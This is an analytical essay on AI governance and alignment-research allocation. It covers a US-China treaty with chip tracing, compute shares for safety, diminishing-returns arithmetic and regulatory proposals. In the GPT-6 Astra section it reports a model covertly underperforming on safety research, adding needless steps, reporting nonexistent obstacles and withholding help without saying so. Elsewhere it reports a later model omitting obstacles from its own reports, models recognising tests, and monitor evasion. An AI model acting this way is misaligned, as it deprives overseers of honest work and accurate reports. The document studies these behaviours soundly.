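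The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), whose author helped write the plan, says that both governments would control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centers that the other side can inspect. The plan estimates that tracing could find 98.5% of chips. Even if China used the remaining 1.5% for a secret military project, the plan calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring technology doesn't exist yet but could be ready in one to two years.

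From the early 2030s, companies in both countries train stronger models under a shared capability ceiling that rises at the same rate for everyone. A developer gains nothing by cutting back on safety, as long as cheating can be detected. Governments therefore need to trust the inspections, but not each other's intentions.

Under the plan, both countries stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, when it is about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to solve alignment over the following years. Billions of copies work on alignment while others work in the economy. Astral Codex Ten expects tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work from these systems. The plan doesn't depend on them being aligned. Operators keep them in secure data centers, where AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people.

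Dividing AI labor this way provides an enormous amount of it for alignment without taking any from customers, because the ceiling limits capabilities research instead. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that companies could, for example, be required to use 80% of their compute for customers and at most 20% for research and development.

The authors don't want to go more slowly than safety requires. They reject a complete and permanent pause, which they call Plan S, because they expect any treaty to break down eventually and a secret project to catch up. New START, the last major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. Better chips and methods could also bring dangerous training runs within reach of hardware too small to track.

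### Is the deal realistic?

The choice in *AI 2040* depends on its stated assumption that the American government makes only good decisions while other countries pursue their own interests. The scenario predicts that China will agree because it shares the fear of losing control and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan fails here because he expects Washington to reject its terms, which would give China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspectors who can verify compliance still can't settle which country should be ahead. I think this is the strongest objection to the plan, although a government that feared losing control of AI more than losing its lead might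 accept a tie.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan is only half a deal because it has no decision procedures. If one government wanted to raise the shared ceiling after a reassuring test and the other didn't believe the test, the two would face the Oversight Committee's problem again, with no majority to settle it.

The AI Futures Project's plan depends on politicians seeing AI safety and competition with China as one problem, and a reader who commented on its announcement doubted that they would. The same reader asked why a frightened government wouldn't take over the AI companies, which the plan leaves in private hands. *AI 2027* includes a version of such a takeover in its slowdown ending. A takeover could make inspections easier, since China would deal with one owner, but it would also put the technology under officials who may want it for weapons.

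Semafor reports that accelerationists dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and the scenario's economy grows by more than 100% in some years. But if the danger is small, even a slowdown that allows such growth would delay benefits for little gain.

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments were far from this deal. Their new AI dialogue was due to cover testing practices, not joint control of chips. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he would regulate American developers first and invite China afterward, which would not need Beijing's consent at the start. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, the United States would lose only part of its lead by doing this. But the plan still requires an American government that believes the warning, and Trump had refused to slow development.

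## Would a small share of AI research labor be enough for alignment?

In *AI 2040*, governments hold AI capabilities constant for years while billions of AI copies work on alignment. A developer in a race would give alignment far less labor. Anthropic's safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, and alignment research was only part of that. A small share could still be enough if AI labor is so plentiful that a few percent of it exceeds all the work people have done on alignment so far.

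### The argument for a few percent

Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If 6% of them worked on alignment around the clock, they would put in 5,400 eight-hour workdays every day, which would take one researcher about 23 years. All human alignment research to date might add up to 5,000 researcher-years, though this is a guess for a field that was tiny until recently. The agents would match that total in seven months if an hour of their work were as productive as an hour of a researcher's, or in almost six years if it were a tenth as productive.

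Diminishing returns also make a small share of research labor more productive than its size suggests. Agents working on the same problem at the same time often try the same ideas, and their experiments compete for the same chips, so doubling the number of agents less than doubles the results. This affects capabilities research most because most of the agents work there.

Suppose research output grows with labor to the power a. Doubling the labor then doubles output if a is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if a is 0.5. If a developer gives alignment a share s of its AI research labor and capabilities research the rest, the ratio of alignment output to capabilities output is

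(s / (1 − s))^a

| Share of labor for alignment | Ratio if a = 1 | Ratio if a = 0.5 | Ratio if a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that agents are equally good at both kinds of research and that a is the same for both. With the exponent of about 0.43 implied by Redwood Research's guess, the ratio would be 31% for a 6% share.

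Falling returns also make the seven-month comparison less impressive. People did their alignment research over many years and could learn from one result before starting on the next. Thousands of agents working at once can put in as many hours but achieve less.

A low exponent also means that a developer loses less capabilities output when it moves labor to alignment. If a is 0.5 and a developer raises alignment from 6% to 20% of its AI labor, alignment output rises by 83% and capabilities output falls by about 8%. If a is 1, alignment output more than triples, but capabilities output falls by 15%. So a developer that cites diminishing returns to defend a small alignment share is also giving a reason why a larger share would slow its capabilities work less.

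### Agents that beat experienced researchers

The best evidence that cheap AI labor can do alignment research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. AI agents tried to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

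The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark, to multi-turn conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to design methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas didn't help.

The comparison favors the agents, because it sets their best methods against designs that people had only one attempt to get right. Eight hours is also very little time for research. But even a tie would matter, because a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent but can't copy an experienced researcher.

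The study covers failures that researchers can already measure with public benchmarks, so the agents could find out whether a method worked. A few percent of a developer's AI labor may well be enough for problems like these. But no benchmark exists for detecting a model that behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested.

### When nobody can tell whether the work is right

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no agent sabotaged it. Much of the research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no exact test of success and many of which are hard for people to supervise. Agents could therefore make a systematic error that neither they nor people notice, and still produce convincing research and a convincing argument that the next model is safe. Unlike a developer whose agents found no solution, a developer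 in this position would go ahead believing that it had succeeded.

Adding more AI agents doesn't catch more errors if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 30% of the time. If five reviewers make their mistakes independently, all five will miss it about 0.2% of the time. If the five are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, they will all miss it 30% of the time, and so will 5,000 copies. A developer could use different models or people as reviewers, but people are the scarcest resource in the plan.

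Feedback on alignment may also be getting worse. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, three researchers describe using agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like bait. An agent that improves a model's score on an alignment test may only have taught the model to recognize the test.

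Engineering has noisy feedback too. In March, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed a standard benchmark's tests. But a maintainer can find what is wrong with a bad code change by reading it, while no one can yet tell whether a model is honest by reading its weights.

### GPT-6 Astra did less on safety research

OpenAI found in 2026 that its best model, GPT-6 Astra, worked worse when the task was safety research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the company's alignment blog. OpenAI's researchers had noticed the model adding unnecessary steps to safety tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One project to measure sabotage by AI models was stuck for days until the team switched to another model.

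The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. Instructing Astra to be careful made its gap 50% larger.

Astra seldom wrote down a decision to do less. Most of the gap remained when the researchers excluded open refusals and runs in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to hold back. The gap shrank substantially only when they excluded every run with even a brief ethical doubt. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates may be higher, because in the experiment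 Astra also underperformed without writing down a decision to do so.

People disagree about how sinister this is. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence of a strategy, and that Astra may find these tasks "sketchy" but not want to refuse openly. Much safety research looks like misuse, because it involves writing attacks and training models to evade monitors. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. If Williams is right, better training might fix the problem fairly easily. But OpenAI had not intended this behavior, and its monitors did not flag it.

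The loss of output matters for the safety share whatever the motive. If Astra's figures held for research in general, each unit of labor would produce about 38% less in alignment than in capabilities research. To make up for this, a developer with a 6% share would have to raise it to about 9% if a is 1, and to about 14% if a is 0.5. Falling returns let a small share achieve more when agents are equally good at everything, but they also mean the share must rise further to compensate for agents that are worse at alignment.

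An auditor couldn't tell from chip-hours whether an agent was holding back. Developers can use another model for safety research, as OpenAI's team did, but then alignment gets an older model while capabilities research gets the newest. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't seem easier to check than GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the newer model is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it describes its own work. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

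### Steps that agents can't share out

Some research steps have to happen in order. Suppose an alignment project would take a team 12 months. Agents could split up nine months of the work, but the other three consist of training a model, judging the result, and then choosing the next experiment. Ten times as much labor would cut the project to 3.9 months, and a hundred times as much would cut it to about 3.1. Beyond that, a larger share of AI labor would save almost no time, because the sequential steps would still take three months.

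People still do much of the judging in AI developers' research. In a November 2026 update, OpenAI reported that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run trained models.

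OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a valuable gain, but it doesn't look like enough extra labor to make the share that goes to alignment unimportant.

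Some estimates are higher. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

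According to a comment on Kwa's note, if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and useful code can't grow faster than that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that the other work limits useful code less strictly or that much of the new code adds little. Another passage in the comments supports the second explanation, since its writer can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

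Through new hires and transfers, the documented workweeks OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. If human judgment is what limits alignment research, this increase may help more than an equal increase in the number of agents.

### Which research speeds up first?

Cotton-Barratt and others forecast that AI will speed up capabilities research before it speeds up alignment research. He notes that capabilities research has clearer measures of success. It also relies more on engineering, where current agents are strongest, and developers have more commercial reason to automate it. A misaligned agent might sabotage alignment research, but it would have little reason to sabotage research that makes its successors more powerful.

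Much alignment research needs less compute than capabilities research. Finding a better way to pretrain models requires large experiments, so extra agents mostly wait for chips. Alignment theory needs hardly any experiments, and monitoring research can often use small models. If compute is the main limit on capabilities research and labor is the main limit on alignment, extra AI labor helps alignment more, and a small share of it achieves more than the formula predicts.

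Capabilities research may also get slower feedback as agents move from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take weeks, unless researchers find shorter tests that predict the results. That could give alignment research time to catch up, but only once agents can do weeks of work without help.

This forecast is about whether alignment or capabilities research speeds up first, so measuring only one can't confirm it. The most detailed measurement so far covers capabilities research.

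### METR's November report

METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where it studied scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found, in a result quoted by thezvi, that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

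METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working on its own.

The estimate depends heavily on how one analyzes the benchmarks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different methods and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's cautions, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. Progress could also speed up as agents take over more research tasks. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff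 said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence for the finding, since the finding is awkward for a company whose chief executive is calling for a slowdown.

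The index can't show whether alignment research also sped up, because most of its tasks have clear answers. If both kinds of research are twice as fast, a 6% share of research labor does as much for alignment relative to capabilities as it did before, but if only capabilities research is twice as fast, it does half as much.

Steps that take a fixed time also become a larger part of the schedule as AI development speeds up. Suppose people need three months to check whether a new model is safe enough to do research on the next one. If new models come once a year, the check takes a quarter of the interval. At twice the pace it takes half, and at four times the pace the next model is ready when the check ends. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the same problem, with each stronger model arriving sooner and leaving less time to verify it.

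The July 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy sets the threshold for automated AI research at capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its review of Anthropic's risk report and did not see the redacted evidence, concludes from the public report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agree with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but find it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

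Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to thezvi, who thinks people have changed their forecasts too much and that the world could still look mostly normal in 2029. With a shorter window, a developer needs to spend a larger share of its AI labor on alignment to get the same amount of research done.

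### What would make 5%, 20% or 50% enough?

If a developer knew how much alignment output it needed for each unit of capabilities output, it could use the formula in reverse to calculate the share of AI research labor that alignment would need.

| Alignment output needed, relative to capabilities output | Share if a = 1 | Share if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
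| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A 5% share would be enough if returns to labor fall steeply and alignment needs less than a quarter of the output of capabilities research. Agents would also have to be as good at alignment as at capabilities, and most of the remaining problems would have to resemble the ten in the August study, with tests that agents can't game. The study supports this for failures researchers can already measure. Astra's results contradict the assumption of equal skill, at least for one of the best models of 2026.

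If a developer spent 20% of its AI research labor on alignment, it could tolerate worse agents. With a = 0.5 and a gap as large as Astra's, alignment research would still produce about 31% as much as capabilities research, compared with 16% at a 6% share. That might be enough if each new model has many of the same alignment problems as the last. The developer would also need people, or reviewers that don't share the agents' blind spots, to check more than three times as much work as at 6%.

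If every gain in capabilities created an equally large alignment problem, alignment would need at least half of all AI research labor. Half would be enough only if agents were as good at alignment research as at capabilities research. With a gap like Astra's, the required share would be between 62% and 72%. Raising the share from 6% to 50% would also cut capabilities output by 27% if a is 0.5 and by 47% if a is 1, so much of the benefit would come from slower capabilities progress.

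All of these conditions assume that alignment research is limited by labor. If its slowest step is instead three months of human checking after each new model, a developer that devotes 50% of its AI research labor to alignment needs the same three months as one that devotes 5%.

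## What could make a safety share hold under competition?

A developer that knows how much alignment research it needs still has to keep doing that much while its rivals do less, and in the 2013 race model, a rival that skimps on safety can overtake it. Voluntary promises such as OpenAI's 20% pledge and Anthropic's pledge to pause didn't hold. Amodei now argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

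A law that bound every developer would remove much of the reason to skimp on safety. It would have to specify what the share is a percentage of, which work counts as safety, when the duty starts, who checks compliance, and the penalty for cheating. OpenAI's pledge was vague about the total and about what counted as safety work, and it had no outside check or penalty.

The penalty for cheating has to be much larger than the gain. Suppose a developer secretly moves its safety compute into capabilities research and finishes its next model six weeks early. If inspectors catch such cheating half the time, they would have to delay the model by more than 12 weeks for cheating to lose more time than it gains on average. Six weeks was worth up to about $4 billion in sales to Anthropic in autumn 2026, so a fine used instead would have to exceed about $8 billion.

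### From a twentieth to a third

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" covers much more than alignment, so a developer could comply while giving alignment far less than a third of its research compute. Still, a third is more than five times the 6% that Anthropic estimated for all its safety work.

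The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes shares of compute instead. The government would eventually require frontier developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The safety floor would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if developers spent all of it on capabilities. The table applies these rules to a developer with 100 units of compute, assuming it spends the rest on capabilities research.

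| Rule | Safety work | Capabilities research | Customers | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July 2026 estimate, if research uses half of compute | 3 | 47 | 50 | 6% |
| A third of research compute | 17 | 33 | 50 | 33% |
| AI Futures Project, starting floor | 5 | 25 | 70 | 17% |
| AI Futures Project, full floors | 25 | 5 | 70 | 83% |

Compared with the first row, the full floors add 22 units of safety work and take 42 units from capabilities research. Much of the protection would therefore come from slower capabilities progress. The developer would also have 20 more units to sell, which makes the rule easier to accept than a pause.

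The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should apply by the time AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. The project recommends piloting a safety floor of 5% to 20% now. A government that waits for the milestone may spend months arguing about whether developers have reached it, while they move on to something more dangerous.

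A November 2026 proposal instead ties a 25% share to a set capability score. A score leaves less room for dispute than a milestone, but a developer could train its models to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested skills and by having AI systems search the developer's research records.

The Institute for Progress wants CAISI, the US testing office, to write guidelines on how developers should divide resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, but it doesn't propose a specific share. The guidelines would set risk thresholds, and if one were crossed, the government would consider moving resources. That is a weak requirement for a rule that has to withstand competition, but the institute doesn't think current automation justifies a stronger one.

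It also suggests that CAISI could subsidize compute for developers' alignment teams. A subsidy would raise the safety share without putting a careful developer at a disadvantage. But CAISI's total proposed budget is at least $84 million a year, less than half of what Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in six months.

### Publishing instead of classifying

Regulators can take years to settle a definition. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the term "critical" incident still has no settled definition. Defining the line between safety and capabilities research is even harder.

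The AI Futures Project would avoid most of this argument by making developers publish the results and code of everything they run on their safety compute. A developer that used those chips for capabilities research would fund the work alone and share the results with its competitors. Auditors with full access to the records would mainly have to check that the developer had published the work. They could approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. A developer could also meet the minimum safety share by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

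Requiring publication has drawbacks. Developers would keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, so the research might apply less well to their newest models. Attackers could use some results, such as a method for evading a monitor. A developer that resented the rule could fill its quota with easy, uninformative experiments. Auditors could confirm that it had published them, but not that they were worth doing.

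A developer could also game the customer floor by selling computing power to a friendly company that uses it to generate training data and sends the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

Gan's calculations suggest that regulators should focus on whether safety work also advances capabilities. He tests fixed shares under 13 sets of assumptions about safety research. In the ten sets where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the risk of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher if the regulator has to choose a share before knowing which set is true. In the other three, it can be 5.9 points higher, because a better-informed regulator could have required more safety work for the same sacrifice.

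### Who should give up the chips?

Gan's allocation paper models a single developer under a regulator. It starts from the full-speed case in his race model, where the developer puts half of its compute into capabilities research and 5% into safety, and the risk of catastrophe over 18 months is 75%. The regulator can move compute to safety from customer services or from capabilities research, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could then overtake the developer.

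Moving compute from customers to safety doesn't delay any model. Moving it from capabilities research does, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level but also means more months in which the existing models could do harm. At the allocation Gan examines, a unit of compute taken from research reduces the danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

But slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will eventually release. If customers could use all of those chips at once, taking compute from research would remove about a quarter less danger per unit of lost service than taking it from customers. If they could use none, it would remove about a third more. The two options are equal if customers can use 63.5% of all compute once the capabilities research is finished. Above this threshold, the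 compute for extra safety work should come from customers, while below it some should also come from capabilities research.

| Rule, with customers paying | Safety share of all compute | Modeled risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Timing matters more than the source of the compute in these results. Allowing cuts to capabilities research lowers the risk by less than another point at this budget. The two-stage rule burdens customers as much as the constant share but cuts the risk by 5.5 points more. It switches after about 12 months under Gan's formula for arrival dates, so the developer does most of its safety work in the first year.

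If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage rule cuts it to about 14%. In both cases the rule roughly halves the cumulative hazard.

These reductions depend on the model's assumptions. The 75% comes from an example that the AI Futures Project made up to explain its proposals, in which regulation cuts the risk to 40%. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match, so in his model a year of safety research at the ordinary 5% share cuts all later danger by about 64%. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms. The main results also assume that the danger ends once AI surpasses every human expert. When Gan lets the danger continue, the constant-share rule leaves a 99% risk.

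The advice to spend early is also disputed. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time late in the process, when the danger is greater and smarter AI systems can do more alignment research. Gan's results imply that shifting compute from customers to safety late in the period could be better only if safety research became more than about three times as productive along the way. In his model, capabilities research becomes ten times as productive for the same compute. Spending late could be right if safety research kept pace, but AI may be slower to automate alignment research than capabilities research.

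A developer's actual accounts can also change where the extra compute for safety should come from. When research exceeds about 64% of compute, the model takes the extra from capabilities research, regardless of customer demand. Anthropic's filings imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so the research share could be lower. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capabilities research rather than ration customers further.

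The model can't show that a safety share would survive competition, because it assumes that the regulator sees every use of compute and can enforce its orders. It also represents the only rival as a 12-month limit, so the rival never responds.

### Rules that set no share

Amodei's November 2026 essay sets out five principles for legislation, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Developers would have to assess risks before training or deploying powerful models. Government-approved testers could block unsafe models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. They could not train or deploy increasingly capable models unless their safeguards kept up.

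Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod" in a nuclear reactor. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the wait. If the law exempted safety work, as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait does, safety teams would use the newest model while capabilities teams used one two or three months older.

How much the wait helps safety teams depends on how quickly models get better at research. Suppose a new model appears every 48 days, about Anthropic's pace in autumn 2026, and each one makes research 10% faster. A 90-day wait would then make capabilities research about 16% slower than it would be with the newest model. For a developer that gives safety work 6% of its research compute, the advantage to safety teams would be equivalent to raising that share to about 7%. If each model made research 50% faster, the same wait would more than halve the speed of capabilities research,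 and the advantage would be equivalent to a share of about 12%. The rule therefore does little at today's pace, but the same rule would have a much larger effect if AI research accelerated sharply.

The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. It sees the same advantage, that people who doubt recursive self-improvement can accept the rule because they expect to lose little by it. Both versions need auditors who can tell whether a model is helping to build its successor. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei himself thought in September that limits on using AI to improve AI might be easier to evade than tests of model behavior.

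His fifth principle resembles the shared capability thresholds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its models met a safety standard before going further. Suppose that reaching the next threshold takes ten months of a developer's whole research compute, and meeting the standard takes four. A developer that spends 6% of its compute on safety reaches the threshold after 10.6 months, with only about 0.6 months of the safety work done. It then needs another 3.4 months to meet the standard, so it finishes after 14 months, the same as a developer that spent 29% on safety from the start.

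A threshold like this removes the reward for neglecting safety without anyone having to count chips. If some safety work can't be hurried, such as people checking results, a developer that neglects safety even finishes later than one that doesn't. But the standard has to be hard to fake. If a model can pass by recognizing the test, a developer can replace the four months of safety work with whatever it takes to pass.

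A government could also tax capabilities research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof) proposes a cap on research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on the size of individual training runs. A tax leaves developers free to choose how they use their compute, but they might move it to serving customers instead of to safety research. To prevent this, the government could exempt safety research, but would then have to define it after all.

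### The employees' letter and the law

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI research. It explains that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't ask for a safety share or an immediate slowdown.

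The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Jan Leike, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. SpaceXAI was absent. Developers would therefore have different levels of staff support for any joint rule.

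thezvi also thinks that developers would benefit selfishly from moving more resources into alignment, because they underinvest so badly. If he is right, they need persuading more than they need a law. But the companies that endorsed the letter already had the power to raise their own shares, and Anthropic's 6% dates from the same month.

Existing American law doesn't set a safety share, and neither does the White House Accord. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used internally. The Institute for Progress notes that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and neither would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model hacked other companies. SB 53 does protect employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, though. Hardly any law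 requires a company to publish how it divides its compute, so a legislated share would need a disclosure rule first.

Federal bills focus on reporting. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would extend reporting to internal models that can substantially speed up AI research without prompting. Officials could use such reports to decide when a safety share should start to apply.

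A testing rule can also fail to constrain developers. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which CAISI would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

Developers could try to agree on a safety share among themselves, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or delay products, and a pact to cap capabilities research might look like one. In his September essay, Amodei said governments might need to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, NDTV Profit reports. A legal minimum would mostly avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of a deal with its rivals. It also fits OpenAI's *a blueprint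 for a federal framework*, which says no single company should decide the pace of AI.

Congress has mostly stalled on AI, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control in January 2027. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

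### Capture and rivals abroad

Some critics see these proposals as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video startup, argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei doesn't say who would control the officials who could stop a model.

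In October, Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). Such a bill could block a dangerous release, but it would do little to stop a company from gradually cutting its alignment team's resources. Amodei's November principles go further. He wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules.

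A compute floor leaves less room for favoritism than a rule based on judgments of risk. The AI Futures Project would ideally cap each developer's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, at about 1% a month in its example. But it admits that a government could use those assessments to punish a company it disliked, while a floor applies to every frontier developer alike. Floors are cruder, though, because a developer that caught its model sabotaging research would need to withdraw the model, whatever its safety share.

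Other critics think the proposals do too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites safety experts who say Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

The most common objection to any national share is that developers in China wouldn't have to follow it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Amodei's answer is to extend the lead. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

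If China came close anyway, the AI Futures Project would let American developers speed up again. That makes a national share easier to pass, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's revised policy, where the promise to delay lapses in a close race with a careless rival. Lawmakers could reduce this weakness by specifying in the law what evidence of Chinese progress would suspend the share and who would have to confirm it. Otherwise a developer could get its chips back by citing an alarming rumor of Chinese progress.
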